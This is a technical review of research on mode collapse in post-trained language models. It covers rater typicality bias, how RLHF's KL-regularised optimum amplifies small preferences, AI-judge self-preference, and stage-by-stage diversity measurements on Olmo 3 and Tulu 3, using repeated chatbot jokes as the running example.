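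A follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), does include comparisons, with the annotators' written reasons. A language model sorted these reasons by topic. About 90% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or similar qualities, and only 5.9% mentioned style. This suggests that the annotators weren't knowingly choosing by style. But the result is weak evidence against a typicality bias, because a person who finds familiar wording easier to read will probably say they chose the answer because it was clearer.

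There is also some evidence that raters value originality. In Open Assistant, an older dataset that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, volunteers rated answers for creativity, humour and quality. More creative answers tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.34), while humour was almost unrelated to quality (−0.10). Most requests to an assistant don't call for a joke, so the humour figure is weak evidence of which jokes people prefer. HelpSteer has no humour rating, and the test doesn't separate jokes from other answers. Applying its result to ChatGPT's 25 jokes therefore requires assuming that raters treat jokes much as they treat summaries and factual answers.

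### Other preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more likely one under a base model. They used five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. In every combination of dataset and model, the preferred answer was the more likely one 54 to 62 percent of the time. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the pattern is real, though often small.

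This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer result, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings and the comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed. Unbiased raters would produce the same pattern if better answers also tend to be more probable. Larger base models generally showed a stronger effect, which also fits this explanation, since a larger model has learned more and should be better at giving correct statements a high probability.

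The four datasets also differ in who did the judging. People compared the summaries in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset and rated the answers in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labeled the answers in UltraFeedback, so that dataset isn't direct evidence about human raters. Skywork Preference mixes labels from different sources.

A dataset with answers from several systems can also make raters seem to prefer typical answers when they don't. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited a dataset in which people chose between descriptions of emotions. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and a simple predictor given only the names of the systems that wrote the two descriptions matched AI judges that read them. If the better systems also write more predictable text, the preferred answers will be more predictable even if no rater cares about typicality. The HelpSteer test avoids this problem because one model wrote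 all the answers.

No independent team appears to have re-estimated α. At least two later papers have adopted the finding without adding new evidence about raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* repeats the claim that annotators favour the likelier of equally correct answers.

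### Do AI judges have the same bias?

If a language model judges the preference pairs, its bias could narrow a chat model just as human bias could. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges with people on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two models. They first measured how much each judge favoured its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

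The researchers suspected that the AI judges favoured text they found easy to predict. GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, so they tested this on six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than users did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the model had written the answer itself. Several Llama models also reacted more strongly to perplexity than people did. On this evidence, replacing human raters with AI judges would tend to increase typicality bias.

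More recent work suggests that predictability explains only part of what AI judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge chose between answers in different languages, and the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still preferred English when perplexity was equal. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even among the texts they found easiest to predict, judges favoured their own, clearly on coding tasks but barely on health questions.

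*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a way to separate a reward model's preference for ordinary answers from its preference for a particular model's style. The method compares an answer's likelihood under one model with its likelihood under a panel of others. An ordinary answer will be likely under all of them, while an answer in one model's style will be more likely under that model than under the others.

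Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether post-training creates the bias in AI judges. They had models from each training stage of two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two short stories in 200 pairs. The Zephyr judges showed no lean towards predictable stories, but the OLMo-2 base model had one before any post-training. Its lean was a little over 2 percentage points for an average pair, whose stories differed in predictability by 0.4 units per token. The HelpSteer estimate implies a lean of nearly 6 points for human raters at the same difference, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

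Post-training did not detectably strengthen the judges' preference for predictable stories in either family. With only ten story prompts, the test can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points on the widest pairs. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, and stories from later stages are more predictable. If the judges disliked something else about the later stories, that could have hidden a growing preference for predictable text.

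## How a slight preference becomes a single joke: a worked derivation

Even if raters only slightly prefer familiar answers, the trained model can end up telling one joke most of the time, because RLHF turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. A short derivation gives the exact size of this effect for an idealized model that has been trained until it cannot improve further.

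### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over answers that π itself generates, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the same answers, where x is the prompt and y is an answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

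−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) log π_ref(y | x)

H(π) is the entropy, which rises as the model spreads its probability more evenly over more answers. The sum rises as the model puts more probability on answers that are likely under the reference model. The penalty therefore encourages variety and keeps the model close to the reference model, and a single weight, β, controls both effects.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − β log π(y | x) has the same value for every answer, where r is the score. Solving for π gives the optimum, π*:

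π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The next step is to replace r with the reward equation of Zhang and colleagues. Inside the exponential, its typicality term, α log π_ref(y | x), becomes π_ref raised to the power α/β, and its noise term disappears into the constant. This leaves

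π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1. If they have any, γ is above 1 and the base model's favourites gain at the expense of everything else.

For a factual question, the quality factor can easily outweigh the typicality factor. Suppose a misconception is twice as likely as the truth under the base model, but the truth scores one point higher on true quality. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, typicality favours the misconception by a factor of 2^6.7, or about 100, while quality favours the truth by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The model therefore gives the true answer rather than the misconception more than 99% of the time. But when several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so their relative probabilities depend only on typicality.

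### Four coffee jokes

Suppose a base model has four equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Take α = 0.57 (the HelpSteer estimate) and β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Then γ = 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and dividing by the total gives about 0.866, 0.126, 0.008 and 0.0001. The chance that two replies give the same joke rises from 30% to about 77%. For five replies, it rises from about 1% to 49%.

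The preference behind this change is small. With α = 0.57, raters would choose the first joke over the second only 54% of the time, yet at the optimum the ratio of the jokes' probabilities grows from 4:3 to almost 7:1.

The KL penalty prevents total collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the probability can be so small that a user would need about 12,500 refreshes, on average, to see the fourth coffee joke.

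The result depends heavily on β and on the units of α. Raising β to 0.57 lowers γ to 2, and most of the variety remains. The HelpSteer estimate of α is per token, so the equivalent weight for a whole joke of 20 tokens is 0.57/20, or about 0.03.

| α | β | γ | Probabilities of the four jokes | Chance that two refreshes match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 30% |
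| 0.57 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.866, 0.126, 0.008, 0.0001 | 77% |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 39% |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.443, 0.305, 0.180, 0.073 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.723, 0.229, 0.045, 0.003 | 58% |

These figures are illustrative. The mathematics shows that a typicality bias sharpens the distribution, but the HelpSteer estimate is too uncertain to tell by how much. With the converted weight and β = 0.1, a user would hardly notice the bias.

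The example also treats each joke as a single text, but the power γ applies to each exact wording. Suppose the 0.40 joke has four equally likely wordings, at 0.10 each, while the 0.30 joke has only one. With γ = 2, the first joke gets 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 before rescaling and the second gets 0.09, so the second becomes more likely. Sharpening therefore favours jokes that everyone tells in the same words. This fits ChatGPT's list of 25 jokes, which all appear word for word on the web, although memorization alone would explain that too.

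### When the majority takes everything

A single joke can also win without any typicality bias. Slocum and colleagues consider two answers and a population of raters, a share p of whom prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model turns this share into a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that difference into the optimum gives

π*(first)/π*(second) = π_ref(first)/π_ref(second) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

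With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer and the base model finds both equally likely, the trained model favors the first by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and gives it about 98% of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' example, raters split 80/20 and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With β = 0.01, even a 52/48 preference between two synonyms would make the model choose the preferred word more than 99.9% of the time.

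The reward model can't distinguish a case where 60% of people love one joke and 40% love the other from a case where everybody is nearly indifferent. Either way, it learns a small difference in score, and training then favors the joke with the higher score.

Some amplification can be useful, because if raters disagree when some of them make mistakes, favouring the majority works like taking a vote. Slocum and colleagues raise this possibility for the preference dataset in their main experiment, where raters disagreed 37% of the time. This is a good argument for amplifying preferences about factual answers, but a weaker one for jokes, where disagreement is often a difference in taste.

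Typicality bias is a special case of majority amplification, in which the majority prefers answers that are already likely under the base model. A majority can also prefer a rare answer. Suppose raters like three of the coffee jokes equally but prefer the fourth to each of them 60/40. With β = 0.1 and no typicality bias, the fourth joke rises from 10% to about 86%, and two refreshes give the same joke about 75% of the time. A user would find this model about as repetitive as the one with γ = 6.7, although it mostly tells a joke that was rare in the base model. A researcher would have to compare the chat model's most frequent joke with the base model's to tell the two causes apart.

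Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Their paper uses α for the weight on entropy; written as η here, to keep it distinct from the typicality weight, it changes the optimum to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/η) × exp(r(x, y)/η)

Setting η = β gives ordinary RLHF. In the 60/40 example, raising η to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's share from 98% to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers that share to 60%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that answer.

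The method could also undo a typicality bias. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, setting η to 0.67 would restore the coffee jokes to exactly 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. But this also weakens the effect of quality. A bad joke that scores one point below an equally common good one is about 22,000 times less likely under ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1, but only about 4 times less likely with η = 0.67.

The ratio η/β acts like a temperature applied to whole answers, so it keeps them in the same order of probability, while an ordinary temperature is applied to each token separately. Slocum and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and generating 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired quality measures with variety measures in nine ways, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine. When they also included top-p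 and two similar ways of cutting off unlikely tokens, their method was best on six.

Both of the DPO model's sample responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor starred a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code and made-up words. Soft Preference Learning gave different names and readable sentences, but its quality also fell at high η, and the best results came well below full proportionality. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%, while DPO did better on the easy and medium ones.

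### A lopsided starting point

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute the mismatch between a trained model and its raters to the reference model. They show that even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, which removes the amplification of majorities, the optimal model matches the raters only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. This is because the optimal model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's.

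Suppose 60% of raters prefer a new coffee joke to an old one, but the reference model tells the old joke 90% of the time and the new one 10%. The weights are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the old joke and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the new one, so the trained model tells the new joke only 14% of the time. If the reference model starts at 99% and 1%, the trained model tells the new joke 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse.

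To see how often reference models are this lopsided, the researchers generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, one answer usually had nearly all the probability of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect this is due to length, because longer answers are generally less probable. If so, much of the imbalance is between short and long answers, and the result is weaker evidence about two jokes of similar length.

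Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that each answer's probability depends only on its score. On its own, this bonus would also encourage gibberish, so their practical version applies it only to answers that have a reasonably high probability under the reference model. On Llama-2-7B, this matched raters' preferences more closely, cutting the mismatch between the model and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. But it did not make the output more varied, as their entropy measure fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

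### Why the target is often a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues analyze the same optimum more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They find that under common settings, if training worked perfectly, the model would put nearly all its probability on one answer.

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities in the optimum is exp(score difference/β). GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a common choice. With this value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely. If two answers have equal scores, their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever β is.

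So without any bias, four equally good coffee jokes would keep their probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. GX-Chen and colleagues still count a very lopsided version of this case as collapse, because they call a target distribution multimodal only if every high-scoring answer has a high probability. Zhang and colleagues use "collapse" for a distribution that has become narrower than the base model's, so by their definition equal scores don't cause it.

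A joke that starts out less likely can catch up if it is better, and β determines how much better it has to be. The fourth coffee joke starts out a quarter as likely as the first. With β = 0.1, it catches up if it scores 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, higher, which means raters prefer it 53% of the time. With a typicality bias of α = 0.57, its true quality has to be about 0.93 higher, and unbiased raters would have to prefer it 72% of the time.

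GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the idea that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty narrows a model because its divergence is "mode seeking". That description fits a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to cover both peaks, so if it covers only one, the more likely reason is that the objective's best solution has only one.

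Their remedy replaces the score of every answer above a quality threshold with the score of one chosen good answer, plus a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the chosen answer at the start. At the optimum, the bonus cancels the difference in starting probability. If all four coffee jokes passed the threshold, each would end up at 25%, even with biased raters, because the method discards score differences above the threshold. A strong enough bias could still push a rare joke's score below the threshold.

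GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to give. With the adjusted scores, the model gave 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

In theory, the optimum with equal rewards keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but in the ordinary runs, training removed one of the answers. Unless that answer was already very rare, something in the training process itself must have contributed.

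### The rich get richer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could do this. They study how probabilities move during training when a model maximizes its average reward, or expected return, without a KL penalty. For two answers i and j, they prove that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward. Because the advantage is multiplied by the probability, a common answer gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward. Each gain makes the common answer more common, which speeds up its next gain.

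Suppose the model tells one of the four coffee jokes half the time, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and otherwise fails to tell a joke. Each joke earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and every joke has an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each joke's probability by its advantage gives 0.10, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025. The first joke's lead over the fourth therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward.

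Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable and does not require unequal rewards. But the example leads to collapse only because the model also produces failures. If every answer were one of the four jokes, the average reward would be 1, every advantage would be zero and training would not change the model. The pressure toward collapse therefore weakens as a model learns to avoid bad answers.

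The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which Sinha and colleagues say merely opposes the pressure to collapse. With the penalty, the optimum for equally good jokes is again the reference model's distribution. But when the penalty is added to their equation, its correction to each joke is also multiplied by that joke's current probability. A joke that has become very rare would therefore recover slowly, and one that never comes up in the training samples gets no direct correction. So a model could stay close to a single answer for a long time even though the optimum includes several. This may have happened in the 1-or-2 experiment.

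Sinha and colleagues remove the multiplier by dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch of samples. In theory, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good goals, the common reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found all four.

This would be harder to apply to jokes, because the software would first have to recognize when two wordings are the same joke. Training a reward model on preferences also determines only the differences between scores. If probabilities were proportional to scores, scores of 2 and 1 would give two jokes probabilities of 67% and 33%, while scores of 102 and 101 would give almost 50% each, even though both pairs represent the same rater preferences.

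### From the formula to a real model

The accounts based on the optimum are compatible because they all use the same formula, but they differ on which part of it matters most in practice. If typicality bias is the main cause, unbiased raters would solve much of the problem. If Slocum and colleagues are right, a model trained with unbiased raters would still turn a narrow majority into near-certainty. Xiao and colleagues' argument would apply even if neither problem existed, since an uneven reference model is enough to narrow what a model says. Sinha and colleagues' argument concerns the path of training, which could make a model narrower than any of these optima.

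The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. Developers train for a limited number of steps, so real training may also stop well before that maximum. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have stopped RLHF early, and that stopping early reduces the imbalance without removing it. The model then keeps more of the reference model's variety, but training still moves it towards the same narrow distribution.

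The chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the loss of variety can be small. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on real user prompts, and a reward model scored its answers. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 really different answers per prompt. Two standard algorithms lowered this to 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the margin of error. A measure of variety based on embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose. With the researchers' adjusted scores, the model gave 4.14 or 4.62 different answers, depending on the form of the KL penalty.

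The derivation of γ contains one more simplification. Zhang and colleagues use π_ref both for the base model, which measures typicality, and for the reference model in the KL penalty, although the latter is normally the SFT model. Keeping the two apart gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If SFT has already made three of the four coffee jokes rare, preference training starts from that narrower distribution. Those three would stay rare even if raters liked all four jokes equally.

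## Where the variety is lost: Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 measured after each stage

To find out which stage makes a model repetitive, researchers have to measure the same model after each one. An early comparison covered only the last stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. The reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each version then wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts, at a temperature of 1.

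The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models hardly differed on a third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether sentences from two summaries contradict or follow from each other. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. The reward model can't be the only reason for that, because when Kirk and colleagues used it just to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the picks were at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries.

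When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries of each post became more alike, even though a higher β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety according to the formula for the optimum.

The finding may not extend far beyond summaries either. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect this is because the measures suit short texts, while RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Because they compared RLHF with SFT rather than with the base model, they also couldn't tell how much variety SFT had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separated the stages in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished texts.

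### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed measurement so far is from April 2026, when Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 (saved copies of a model at different points in its training), all with 7 billion parameters. These were the base model, three successive stages of Think, three of Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero. The 15 tasks range from mathematics and code to news summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and most have 500 prompts. Every model wrote 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For Think, the researchers deleted the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

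The main measure of variety is the average distance between embeddings, which was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety on that task.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Kept by RL-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
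| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |
| General instructions | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 76% |
| Contested values | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95% |
| Real user requests | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 89% |
| One-line news summaries | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 94% |
| Geometry problems | −46 | +3 | +4 | −9 | −42 | +2 | 92% |

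Expressing losses as percentages of the base model's variety understates the effect of the later stages. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety from Instruct, which was more than a third of what remained after SFT.

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, so Karouzos and colleagues look to the data to explain why they lost variety at different stages. Think's SFT set has about 2.3 million examples, all written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's set is about as large but draws on more sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. They think Think lost most of its variety during SFT because it imitated two similar teachers, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct kept more of its variety through SFT and lost much of it during DPO. Both models ended with about the same variety, so if they are right, the data would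 affect when variety is lost more than how much remains.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Average variety fell to 38% of the base level after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT on the broader data, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The rise means that training on different example answers can bring back some lost variety. But nobody knows how much variety a base model would keep if it trained directly on Instruct's data.

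The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, since Instruct's examples also leave out the reasoning and include calls to software functions. A developer could isolate the effect of the number of teachers by training copies of one base model on equally large sets of answers from one, two and ten teachers, with the same prompts each time. Karouzos and colleagues write only that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data, and they list tests of this kind as future work.

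On open-ended requests like "tell me a joke", Think and Instruct differ much less than their averages suggest, and most of the loss in variety came before either model was trained on preference pairs. On stories, general instructions, contested values and real user requests, variety after SFT was 52% to 75% below the base level in Think and 47% to 65% below it in Instruct. DPO removed no more than 15% from either. Instruct's large losses at DPO came from other tasks, such as summarizing news, solving algebra and geometry problems and predicting code output. DPO removed more variety than SFT on only 6 of the 15 tasks.

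RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety, but this is weak evidence about how RLHF affects variety. RL-Zero's rewards come mostly from checkable tasks, and the training hardly changed how the model writes. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected by chance. On general instructions, however, three of the six versions lost between 44% and 51% of their variety.

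The Olmo 3 results also can't show whether human raters caused the loss of variety. Many of the model's preference pairs come from delta learning, which marks a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged others. Any typicality bias in these pairs would have reached Olmo 3 through other models.

### Stories, with and without reasoning

The base model's stories were more varied than its answers to any other task. Sixteen stories written to the same prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories. After SFT, the score fell to 2.9 for Think and 3.2 for Instruct, and both finished models scored 2.6.

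The stories' wording became more varied over the same period. A measure based on distinct sequences of words rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model. The 16 stories told much the same tale in many different sentences, though they still differed somewhat in content. All the finished models scored above 1 on the classifier-based measure, meaning that sentences from two stories contradicted each other more often than one followed from the other.

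The shared temperature of 0.6 did not cause the drop. When Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at its recommended settings, its story score rose from 6.9 to 7.9 and its average distance across all tasks from 0.32 to 0.37.

They also tested whether Think loses variety because it reasons before it answers. A model might generate several jokes in its reasoning and then give the same safe one each time. They inserted an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, so that the model had to answer at once. If the reasoning caused the narrowing, variety should have returned.

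Without reasoning, the variety of Think's Reddit summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Variety more than doubled on one set of news summaries and nearly doubled on the other. Despite these per-task results, the paper reports no recovery on any task and concludes that the collapse lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

Much of this regained variety may come from bad summaries. The AI judge preferred Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and only 13% without. On the other 12 tasks, average variety was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, stories regained only about 13% of the variety that training had removed, and their quality barely fell. So the conclusion holds at least for open-ended writing, and a user can't restore the lost variety by switching the reasoning off.

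### Poems from Tulu 3

Tulu 3, an older open model family built on Meta's Llama 3.1, also has published checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter version, which is ten times the size of the Olmo models, to continue poems from their openings. The results here come from direct prompting, where each request asks for one continuation. The researchers measured variety in the same general way, by the distance between embeddings, but expressed it as a percentage.

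| Stage | Variety of poems | Change from the stage before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 45.4% | – |
| After SFT | 20.8% | −24.6 points (54% lower) |
| After DPO | 10.8% | −10.0 points (48% lower) |

SFT removed almost two and a half times as much variety as DPO did. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' view that raters' preferences are a fundamental cause of mode collapse, because raters play no part in SFT. They acknowledge the drop after SFT and point out that a model needs SFT to learn to follow instructions. Part of that drop is probably harmless, since some of the base model's variety may come from text that isn't a poem at all.

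But DPO also halved the remaining variety, and by then the model could already answer requests. A drop of that size is equally consistent with typicality bias and with the amplification of majority preferences.

In Olmo 3's stories, DPO removed less than a fifth of the variety that remained after SFT, compared with about half in Tulu 3's poems. The two measurements differ in model size, training data, task and embedding model, so the gap has no single obvious explanation. In both families, though, SFT removed more variety than preference training, which narrowed a distribution that was already much narrower than the base model's.

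### Lost variety or lost errors?

Some of the base model's variety consists of wrong answers, broken code and text that ignores the request. If post-training removed only these, measured variety would fall, but users would lose nothing they wanted.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this kind of quality control explains much of the drop. They also point to a change in the form of the answers. On a disputed question, a base model may argue for one side in one reply and the other side in the next, while a chat model may give both sides in every reply. The chat model's replies then look nearly identical, but each contains the range of views that the base model spread over several. "Overton" in the title refers to this second pattern, after the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider reasonable. To detect it, the researchers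 had a model label each reply as answering yes, no or both.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They count variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard, and by that measure preference-tuned models score higher. Suppose one model writes 16 different programs, of which two work, while another writes 16 working programs of four different kinds. The first model's output is more varied overall, but the second gives a programmer four kinds of working program to choose from instead of two.

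Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure how much of the lost variety was real narrowing and how much was the removal of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, they calculated variety once for all 16 replies and once for the correct ones only. On school mathematics problems, variety among all replies fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Among correct replies, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop was 0.121 overall and 0.085 among correct replies, which suggests that about 70% of the loss was real narrowing and the rest was the removal of mistakes.

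The split depends heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put the share of real narrowing at 83% for instructions with checkable requirements (such as a length limit), 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% for two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval respectively. These shares are rougher than they look, since the simple division above gives about 65% for MBPP rather than 38%, and higher figures than theirs for mathematics too.

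The HumanEval figure is especially unreliable because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two correct solutions to a problem, so the base model's figure comes from at most 23 problems. These are presumably the easiest ones, where solutions are likely to resemble each other anyway. The finished models' figures cover nearly the whole set.

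The choice of measure also matters for code. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, they found that the programs had become more alike, with the average difference falling from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think.

The quality-control argument is harder to apply to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Think lost 79% of the base model's variety there, and its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Accuracy should have risen if the lost answers had mostly been mistakes. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16 also fell, from 28.5% to 19.3%. Scores this low suggest that the automatic marking was strict and may have counted some acceptable answers as wrong. Even so, Think seems to have lost variety without becoming more truthful.

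Variety among a model's answers can also be useful when only one answer is right, because taking the most common of 16 answers cancels out scattered mistakes. On algebra problems, Think without reasoning and one version of RL-Zero were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On school mathematics, where Think was already right 93% of the time, the same procedure raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

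### Why jokes are harder to judge

Jokes have no answer key, so nobody can split their lost variety in the same way. Human raters or an AI judge must first decide which jokes are good enough to count. If they share the bias toward familiar jokes that the test is supposed to detect, they will reject many unfamiliar ones, and the loss of those jokes will look like quality control.

Lake and colleagues' argument is also weaker for jokes. One reply about a tax proposal can give the case for and against it, but a reply to "tell me a joke" normally contains one joke. If 16 replies all contain the scarecrow joke, the user gets only one joke, however good it is.

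Stories are the nearest substitute in the Olmo 3 data, and they give mixed evidence. After SFT, the AI judge preferred Instruct's stories to the base model's 93% of the time, so the large loss of variety at that stage came with a large gain in quality. By the end of training, variety had fallen by about another quarter, but the judge's preference had risen only to 97%. A score that starts at 93% has little room to rise, though, and AI judges may favour predictable text.

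In a better test, people would rate how funny the jokes from each stage are and say which ones they had heard before. Researchers would then count the different jokes at each stage that people found funny, with a separate count for those that were new to them. If the base model produced few funny jokes among many failed attempts, the quality-control argument would apply to jokes too. If it produced many funny jokes that the chat model no longer tells, training would have removed variety that users wanted. Asking about familiarity would also help separate jokes people dislike from jokes they have heard too often, which a single quality rating can't do.

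## Repeated jokes without any preference training

A model can repeat the same few jokes after SFT alone. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on example answers with the standard cross-entropy loss, and printed ten of its replies to "Tell me a funny joke." Four were about a chicken that went to a séance "to get to the other side". Three were the joke about atoms that commercial chatbots also tell. The other three were about a toothless bear, a fish that hits a dam, and the chicken on the playground slide from ChatGPT's list of 25.

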